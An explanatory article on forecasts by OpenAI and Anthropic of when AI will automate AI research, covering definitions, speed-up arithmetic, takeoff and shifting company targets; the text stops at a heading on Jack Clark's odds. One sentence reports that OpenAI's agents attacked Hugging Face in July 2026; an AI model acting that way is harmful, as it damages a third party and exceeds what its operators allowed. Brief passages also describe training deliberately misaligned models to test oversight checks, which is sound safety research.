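# When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect AI to automate AI research

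## What would it mean for AI to automate AI research?

AI research is all the work of making better AI models: choosing questions, designing and coding experiments, running them, analysing the results and training the models. AI automates that work to the extent that AI systems do it in place of people. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades. Some observers now see the use of AI inside the leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming.

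Leaders of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have given dates for when they expect AI to automate their companies' research. The dates matter because a company whose AI does AI research may get its next, stronger AI sooner, while the companies' safety plans depend on having time to test each model and fix its faults before a much stronger one arrives. But "automating AI research" can mean anything from writing code to running a laboratory without people, so a date is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning is intended.

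### The stages of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, grouped in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, took the idea from O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same phases to classify what the company's researchers hand over to AI.

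A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 passes through all six. It studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how the work went.

"Decide" means choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Anthropic's staff did this when they chose the problem. "Design" covers research ideas and engineering specifications, and the staff did part of this too by setting how to score the answer. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) then proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

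"Build" covers code and datasets. "Run" covers training and test runs, the hardware they use, and serving finished models to users. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. They also analyzed the results to choose what to try next, and communicated their findings to other agents working in parallel.

Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor had been 60 points and the ceiling 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The result is impressive, but the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and the agents had a scoring rule from the start. Much of AI research has no such rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers must manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change improved a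 model.

Even within a phase, AI can automate some tasks more than others. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks under close direction; at 4, it leads and a person supervises; and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. According to OpenAI figures from November 2026, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the company's agents complete, without human help, 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of assignments to write the code that serves models to users.

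### Four milestones that are easy to confuse

The easiest milestone is for AI to write most of the code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. That figure covers only one part of Build, and it depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The percentage also doesn't translate directly into output. One guess, in a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is that engineers are less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

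Doing assigned research tasks is a bigger step for AI. A person picks a well-defined task, and the AI carries it out. OpenAI calls such a system an automated research intern, and its definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so it doesn't need to be able to choose which tasks are worth doing.

An AI that runs whole projects must decide which experiment to run next, when to give up on an approach, and what a surprising result means. OpenAI calls such a system an automated AI researcher and aims to have one, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Anthropic has run a small test of this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how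 the session ended, compared the suggestions with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the models are still some way from replacing a good researcher.

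The last milestone is an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes testing for this by asking how much the leading company's progress would slow if it fired its entire technical staff. She counts AI research as fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25%. She also names three points on a longer scale. At "adequacy", AI makes some progress without people, however slow. Farming hasn't reached this point, because tractors still need people to run them. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", progress would go faster without the people. Her 25% threshold lies somewhat past parity and short of supremacy. Cotra thinks switching between such definitions can easily double or triple the forecast time for someone who expects powerful AI within a few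 years.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Companies often report what share of the work AI does, but this can be very different from the speed-up, which is what matters for the pace of AI. The speed-up is the pace of progress with AI help divided by the pace without it, so a 2x speed-up means two years of progress in one year.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 80 days' worth of the work and does it ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a speed-up of 5. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*), which cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*) however large *s* becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper about computers with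 many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents, treating the novel part of a job as the part that does not shrink.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Limit if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The right-hand column rises slowly and then very steeply, so automating the last few per cent of the work matters far more than automating the first fifty. The middle column shows that the AI's speed matters as well as the share of work it does, because an AI that is ten times faster can never give more than a tenfold speed-up. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of tasks AI can do ("capability") from its output per unit of computing ("efficiency"), and models each as improving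 at its own rate.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its research and development, a figure that is easy to misread. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can do most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. If that work had filled 26% of working time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research and development would be 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could well be higher, since Claude also helps with the remaining 74%.

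The formula is a simplification because it treats work as a single line of steps. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which uses the same calculation for chip design, cautions that "real workflows are not serial". People also do more work when labour is cheap. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, probably nobody would have done it. Such work raises AI's share of the work done without bringing the next model four years closer. The bottleneck also moves. Anthropic found that once AI was producing much more code, human review became the slow step.

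Making researchers faster would not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power, and faster researchers don't automatically get more of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, and Redwood puts that required speedup at about 40 times. Nobody has measured this well, and the estimates are so far apart that two people can agree on how much AI helps a researcher and still disagree widely about how fast AI is improving.

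### Recursive self-improvement, takeoff and the continuity assumption

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. It is "full" when the loop needs no human involvement. ABC News reports that companies define the term differently. Some count any contribution from AI to the next model, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. Others use the term only for a fully autonomous loop.

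Takeoff is the period in which AI's contribution to AI research makes progress accelerate. The pace keeps rising during a takeoff, whereas a company that doubles its pace once and stays there has only had a speed-up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which years of advances fit into months or less. More than twenty researchers signed the paper, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Better AI adds research labour, but each further advance is harder to find, so whether the pace keeps rising depends on which effect is stronger. The paper uses *r* for the balance between them. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

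Existing central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At their average, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace would rise tenfold in roughly a year and a half. That calculation assumes full automation from the start and ignores any shortage of computing power or data. The estimates are also uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1.

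The continuity assumption is the premise that capabilities grow without large sudden jumps, so that problems appear first in weaker systems, where people can fix them. It underlies iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger models and using what developers learn from each one to make the next one safer. But even if capabilities grow smoothly, they can change a lot between tests. If some ability doubles every four months and a company tests a new model every four months, each model is twice as able as the last. If progress became ten times faster and the testing schedule stayed the same, the ability would double ten times between tests, making each model about a thousand times as able as the last.

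### Forecasts, targets, extrapolations and claims

The companies' statements about all this come in several forms, and it would be unfair to score them the same way.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. They put it at 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. One outcome can't show that this estimate was wrong, because judging whether the forecasters' probabilities are reliable takes many of their forecasts.

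A company target, such as OpenAI's target of March 2028, is a goal with no stated probability of success, and the company has some control over whether it is met. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development of systems it cannot adequately safeguard, so it could miss the date because of caution rather than difficulty.

A conditional extrapolation says what will follow if a trend continues, so it isn't false if the trend breaks and the predicted date turns out wrong. Anthropic's essay extrapolates from results by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete about half the time. In early 2026 that length had reached 12 hours, with Claude Opus 4.6, and had been doubling roughly every four months. Three more doublings would take a year and give 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, which is how Anthropic concludes that AI could do tasks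 that take people several weeks in 2027 "if this trend holds".

A claim about the present can be checked now, but doing so usually requires data that only the company has. For example, OpenAI's announcement that it has an automated research intern begins "according to our measurements".

Scoring any of these statements requires recording who made it and when, what milestone they meant, the deadline, how confident they were, and who decides whether the milestone was reached. The table below does this for the two OpenAI statements, Anthropic's extrapolation, and one from Chan and colleagues, who write that some tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

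| Speaker and date | Milestone | Deadline | Confidence | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Stated as fact | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "Strong progress"; no probability | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | "Could", if the trend holds | Nobody named; METR's measure is the natural test |
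| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | "Tentative" | Nobody named; METR's measure is the natural test |

The last column is the weakest. METR has said that Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, was near the top of what it could measure without new tasks, so its tests, the natural way to check the two extrapolations, may not reach as far as the milestones. A claim that takeoff has begun is even harder to score. Chan and colleagues concede that they leave a precise definition of the start of an intelligence explosion to future work.

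## What has OpenAI predicted?

OpenAI's best-known forecast is that it will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, announced that date in October 2025. The company has since kept the date but described the system more modestly. A plan from 2023 had a narrower aim and an earlier deadline.

### The 2023 plan to automate alignment research

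In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, for systems much smarter than people. People can't judge the behaviour of such systems reliably enough for the usual training methods to work. The plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

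The team proposed training such a system on work too difficult for people to mark by having other AI systems help with the marking. The team would then search the trained system automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its checks caught them.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The automated researcher was a step toward that goal and would have had to arrive well before then, though OpenAI gave no date for it. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it might not succeed. It also said that a solution would have to come with evidence that convinced researchers in machine learning and safety. OpenAI's later targets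 for automating research don't require it to convince outside researchers.

The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. The team's deadline hasn't passed yet. OpenAI still gives alignment research as one of its reasons for wanting an automated researcher, but its later targets cover all AI research, so the same system could also speed up the development of stronger models.

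### The livestream of October 2025

Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that takeoff had started. In a livestream on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) made public two internal goals for automating AI research. The first, Pachocki said, was to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 that could meaningfully speed up its researchers by using a lot of computing power. The second was to have a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" by March 2028, which he also called "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher".

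In a recap on X, Altman used the phrase "true automated AI researcher". He expected the systems to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

Pachocki said OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates but was planning around them. Altman called the goals "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." On X he wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". These statements don't give a probability. Someone who gives the March 2028 goal a 30% chance and someone who gives it 70% could both call it plausible.

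Pachocki also said OpenAI believes "it is possible" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is less than a decade away from superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than all of us "on a large number of critical axes". This commits him only to some chance of superintelligence before late 2035. In 2023 OpenAI had written that superintelligence could arrive "this decade". Pachocki's statement extends that window by about five years, though both allow for an earlier date.

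Altman also thought it plausible that models would begin to make small scientific discoveries in 2026, and medium or perhaps larger ones by 2028.

A viewer asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would arrive. Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that it was more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher and define what that means. But the two men said little in the livestream about what it means. Neither named a test the system would have to pass or a share of OpenAI's research it would have to do, and neither said who would decide whether it qualified.

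### Why OpenAI expected it so soon

Pachocki argued mainly from the length of the tasks that models can do, measured by how long they take people. He estimated that models at the time could do tasks of about five hours, because they matched the best contestants in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school pupils. Altman described the progression as five seconds, five minutes and five hours. If it continues, models should reach tasks that take people days and then months.

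OpenAI didn't publish a calculation behind its dates, but a rough one suggests that the two goals are consistent. Suppose an intern's task takes three eight-hour days, or 24 hours. For task length to grow from 5 hours to 24 in the eleven months to September 2026, it would have to double about 2.3 times, or once every 4.9 months. At the same rate, it would reach roughly 310 hours by March 2028, eighteen months later. That is about eight working weeks, which could reasonably count as a "larger research project". This rate is slower than the four-month doubling in Anthropic's extrapolation.

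Pachocki expected the growth to continue partly because of better algorithms and larger training runs. He emphasized test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more computing power lets it write more steps, check them and try other approaches.

He said there were "orders and orders of magnitude to go", because it would make sense to use entire data centres for something as valuable as a scientific breakthrough. The room for growth is large, since a job that occupies 100,000 chips for a month uses about seven million times as much computing as one that occupies ten chips for an hour. But nobody knows how far results keep improving as the computing increases.

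Another reason he gave was that the gaps between past milestones had been getting shorter. Computers beat people at chess, then at Go, then learned to use natural language and to solve mathematical problems.

This is a stronger argument that AI will handle longer tasks than that it will automate research. Olympiad problems have scoring rules that much of AI research lacks, and extra computing helps most when a model can tell which of its attempts worked. In a March 2026 podcast, Pachocki said that OpenAI was extending reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to longer tasks and to subjects where results are harder to check.

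Longer tasks also require much greater reliability. If a model has a 13% chance of making a fatal mistake in any given hour, it will complete a five-hour task about half the time. To complete a 310-hour task as often, it would need to cut that chance to about 0.2%. So between October 2025 and March 2028, models would have to become roughly sixty times less prone to fatal mistakes, or much better at noticing and undoing their mistakes.

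### Pachocki's interview in spring 2026

Pachocki described both systems more fully in a March 2026 interview for MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). Heaven reported that the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. The intern was now meant to handle tasks lasting a few days, as in OpenAI's later definition.

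The 2028 system would consist of many agents working together, which Pachocki pictured as "a whole research lab in a data center". It would tackle problems too large or complex for people alone, according to Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*. A laboratory is a more ambitious goal than the single researcher described in the livestream, because it runs many projects at once and has to choose between them.

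His account of his own work gives some idea of how much is left to automate. A year earlier, he had typed all his code himself, without even using autocomplete. By the time of the interview, he had handed over much of Build and Run to AI, which could finish over a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding. But he kept Design for himself and still wouldn't let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

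Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection with OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the success of coding agents was largely driving interest in automated research systems, and that it raised the question of whether AI could do similar things in broader areas of science. The Information had reported after the livestream that OpenAI concentrated so heavily on coding partly because it hoped to automate research. The forecast looks reasonable if the harder parts of research turn out to resemble coding, but progress in coding is a poor guide to the date if those parts depend on choosing good problems and interpreting unclear results.

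### From June to November 2026

In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) described the March 2028 goal in new terms in *Built for broad benefit*. By then, they wrote, OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working "in tandem with our own researchers". They expected AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. They also wrote that entirely automating everything "is not the future we want".

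On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time. In the livestream, Pachocki had defined an intern as a system that speeds up researchers. The new definition dropped that requirement, though OpenAI believes its tools do speed them up. The company kept its March 2028 target for the automated AI researcher, reported "strong progress", and specified that the system should be able to work "under human supervision". There was still a lot to automate, though researchers were using agents more for every type of research work than in January. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

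In *An Alien Mind*, a more personal essay published the same day, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He didn't say what those results were. He thought that if development stayed on its present path, the systems of the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and would increasingly drive their own development.

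Pachocki did not recommend that path. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that this call for caution came alongside OpenAI's date. OpenAI did not change the date, even after pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer on the latest models it planned to release.

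In his newest forecast, from November, Pachocki gave an earlier date, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text and code. OpenAI measures how well the model does this by log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores are better.

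Pachocki argues by analogy with mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After it upgraded a model, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another. Deep learning also has simple ideas that people overlooked for years, so a slightly better model might quickly find many of them. If he is right, AI could transform AI research before OpenAI has an automated researcher, because a model can supply the ideas while people still run the projects.

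The analogy is weak in one respect, because mathematicians can check a proof without training anything, while AI researchers have to train a model, sometimes a large one, to test a pretraining idea. Computing power would therefore still limit them. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

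The scores cover only pretraining and depend on the data and on how a model divides up text, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they were released almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from other parts of training. He also reports a concern from the researcher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this and thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is accelerating.

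In *Sam Altman says a machine for scientific discovery is closer*, Buntz reports that Altman now thinks such a machine is nearer than he had expected.

### Has "automated researcher" come to mean less?

| Date | What OpenAI expected by March 2028 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "fully automated AI researcher" that delivers larger projects autonomously | "Plausible"; "may totally fail" |
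| March 2026 | Many agents forming "a whole research lab in a data center" (2028, no month) | A goal; no probability |
| June 2026 | AI doing "a significant fraction" of research alongside OpenAI's staff | "May" |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision | "Strong progress" |

OpenAI has dropped the word "fully", and its description now includes people. This could affect whether it is judged to have met its goal in 2028. If AI were then doing 40% of OpenAI's research, but people still chose every project and stepped in whenever the agents got stuck, OpenAI would have met the June description and could argue that it had met the September one. It would have missed the goal it set in October 2025, because the system couldn't deliver larger projects autonomously. Research would also speed up only modestly. By Amdahl's law, automating 40% of the work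 would make it at most about 1.7 times faster, if nothing else changed.

Supervision may reflect how OpenAI plans to use the system more than what the system can do. A professor, for example, supervises doctoral students who carry out whole projects. Even in the livestream, Pachocki expected people to keep setting high-level goals, so OpenAI never promised a laboratory without people. In September he wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research was keeping people involved, rather than achieving the automation, which suggests that he hasn't lowered his expectations.

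The reply is convincing for September but not for June. "A significant fraction" describes how much work AI will do, and is clearly less than full automation. The events of the summer can't explain that wording either, because Altman and Pachocki published it on 8 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's leaders still expect a very capable system but have committed themselves to less.

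OpenAI has also become more explicit about what it doesn't want. In November it wrote that its reports on research acceleration should not be read as "an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the same month that they strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

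A fair test of the original forecast would be whether, in March 2028, the system can take a project of several weeks from a question to a result without a person having to step in, however closely OpenAI chooses to supervise it. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded without help on 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

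## What has Anthropic predicted?

Anthropic's best-known forecast is broader than OpenAI's target of an AI that does research on AI. It describes AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and runs as millions of fast copies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls this "powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In several statements since 2024, he and the company have given 2026 or 2027 as a date for its arrival, with very different degrees of confidence.

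Two other forecasts are narrower. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated the odds that AI will build its own successor without people. In June Anthropic extrapolated the length of the tasks AI will be able to do in 2027.

### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), defined powerful AI as a model, probably similar to today's language models, with six properties:

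- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
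- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one, as people do.

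A million copies of the model, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people. Amodei noted that computing clusters were projected to be large enough to run millions of copies in about 2027.

He wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", but that it could also take "much longer". He gave no latest date or probability, so even an arrival in 2040 would be consistent with what he wrote. He then set timing aside, because the essay was about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

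### How "could" became "we expect"

Amodei added a latest date to his forecast in February 2025. In a statement Anthropic published after an AI summit in Paris, he said the country of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He used the forecast to argue that governments were moving too slowly.

In its 6 March response to a request for advice from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the first page, it made the much stronger claim that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". The president's term ends in January 2029, almost two years before the latest date in Anthropic's earlier prediction, and the new claim omits the earlier qualifier "almost".

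The definition in the submission is also easier to meet. It has four properties instead of six, requires the AI to match Nobel Prize winners rather than surpass them, and leaves out the number of copies and their speed. A single slow system could have all four properties, although Anthropic still described AI that meets the definition as a country of geniuses.

In its web summary of the submission, Anthropic made a stronger prediction, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission gave only an earliest date, and had "2027" instead of "early 2027". Anthropic attributed the summary's prediction to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay contains no such forecast.

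People still repeat this firmer version, as in the title of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic published the sentence, so it is fair to hold the company to it. But the submission is probably a better guide to what Anthropic believed, because someone writing a summary for the web is more likely to drop a hedge by accident.

### The January 2026 essay

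Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about the risks of powerful AI. It uses the same six-part definition of powerful AI as *Machines of Loving Grace*, his earlier essay on the benefits. He wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. He thought there was a "decent chance" it would come in that time and a "very strong chance" it would come in the next few years.

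His main argument rests on scaling laws, the finding that AI gets predictably better as developers give it more computing power and more training tasks. He wrote that three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, while now some of the best engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. If the exponential trend continues, he wrote, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He conceded that the trend might not continue, but noted that it had lasted a decade.

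Scaling laws predict that scores will rise, but they don't give a date for the "country of geniuses" because nobody knows which score corresponds to doing science better than a Nobel Prize winner. Two people could accept the same trend and still disagree by years about when AI will reach that level.

When Amodei wrote the essay, AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on the next models. He thought this loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next autonomously. Of his forecasts, this is the most similar to OpenAI's March 2028 goal, but it is more demanding because OpenAI expects people to supervise its automated researcher.

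Some press coverage dropped Amodei's hedges. Fortune (2026) accurately reported his view that powerful AI may arrive as soon as the next one to two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), however, described a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses will be a reality within a year or two. Amodei was that confident only about the next few years. He also expected many of the effects on society to come a few years after the technology.

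### Ten years, or one to three?

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a 90% chance that the country of geniuses will exist within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories making AI chips. He attributed the other half to the possibility that AI never fully masters work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He thought the second possibility unlikely because he already saw models applying skills from work that is easy to check to work that isn't. Later in the interview he put the ten-year figure at 95% or 99%.

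He was much less confident about an early arrival. He had "a hunch", which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. That means even odds by February 2028 or February 2029, depending on which range he meant. If he gives 50% to the first three years and 90% to the first ten, that leaves 40% for years four through ten.

His other remarks don't all fit these numbers. He said he had "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years, and that 2028 was at the slow end of what he found plausible. He also recalled having predicted "2026, maybe 2027" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is firmer than what he wrote there, and added that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. The figures are best read as rough impressions. He is close to certain about the 2030s and leans modestly toward the next three years.

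Patel doubted the early date because models don't learn on the job. His example was a video editor, who after six months knows the audience and the employer's taste. Amodei replied that a model can read in one sitting what would take a person days or weeks, and that this may be enough. He also thought there was a good chance of solving the rest of the problem within a year or two. Patel then asked why solving it wouldn't reveal another missing ability, as had happened before. Amodei disagreed because researchers had repeatedly named barriers, such as understanding meaning or reasoning, that models later overcame as they grew.

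Much of the disagreement about his date is over whether more training will close the remaining gaps. One to three years is reasonable if it will, but if even one gap needs a new idea, the trend is little help in predicting when someone will have it.

### Why being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company

Patel also asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power. A true country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expects one soon should want the largest data centres it can get.

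Amodei answered with an example based on Anthropic's own growth. Its revenue had risen about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If this continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order now what it wants to use then. Suppose it commits to spending $1 trillion a year on computing from the end of 2027:

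| What happens to revenue | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| It grows tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| It grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| The tenfold growth comes a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that if Anthropic orders too much computing, even $800 billion of revenue would not save the company. If it orders too little, it loses some sales and has less computing for research, but it survives. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to buy as if powerful AI will come later than it expects. Amodei was also less sure about revenue than about the technology. Trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after the "country of geniuses", or conceivably five, because large companies are slow to adopt new tools and new drugs need clinical trials.

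Patel objected that a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could start its own companies or work on better AI. Amodei replied that research brings diminishing returns, so spending $1 trillion a year on computing would not be much better than spending $300 billion. He added that the industry was building roughly what his forecast implied. It was adding 10–15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

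Anthropic's caution is consistent with a 50% chance of arrival within one to three years, but less consistent with its web summary, which uses the words "we expect" for arrival in late 2026 or early 2027.

### How the country of geniuses relates to automated AI research

A country of geniuses could, by definition, do AI research, because each copy would be better than a Nobel Prize winner at programming, mathematics and engineering, and could work alone for weeks. But an AI could run a machine-learning laboratory without being able to design a drug or write a good novel. Automated AI research is therefore the easier milestone and should arrive no later. If the country of geniuses has even odds of arriving by some date, automated AI research should have at least even odds by then.

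AI that helps build AI is also one route to the country of geniuses. Amodei thinks more training with existing methods may be enough without it, but he wrote in January 2026 that the ordinary trend probably underestimates future progress because AI is now contributing to that progress.

In the interview, Amodei estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why the leading companies kept overtaking each other every few months instead of the one with the best coding model pulling ahead. Amodei said a 5% speed-up had been too small to notice and the advantage was only now beginning to grow.

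A 20% speed-up lets a company do twelve months' work in ten, which is still small for someone expecting powerful AI in one to two years. Powerful AI could arrive that soon only if the ordinary trend is enough on its own or the speed-up grows quickly. Amodei expects the speed-up to grow, but he also called AI research "a superset of coding" and said that some parts of that research were not going fast.

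Amodei had been more reserved about the loop in 2024, when he wrote in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would probably create even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine. This is because extra intelligence helps less and less when something else, such as data or the speed of experiments, limits the work. He was writing about scientific progress after powerful AI arrives, so this doesn't contradict his later view of how it will arrive. But the same limit applies inside an AI company. In his definition, the millions of copies run on the computers that trained the model, so copies doing AI research would have to share chips with their own experiments.

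### Jack Clark's odds

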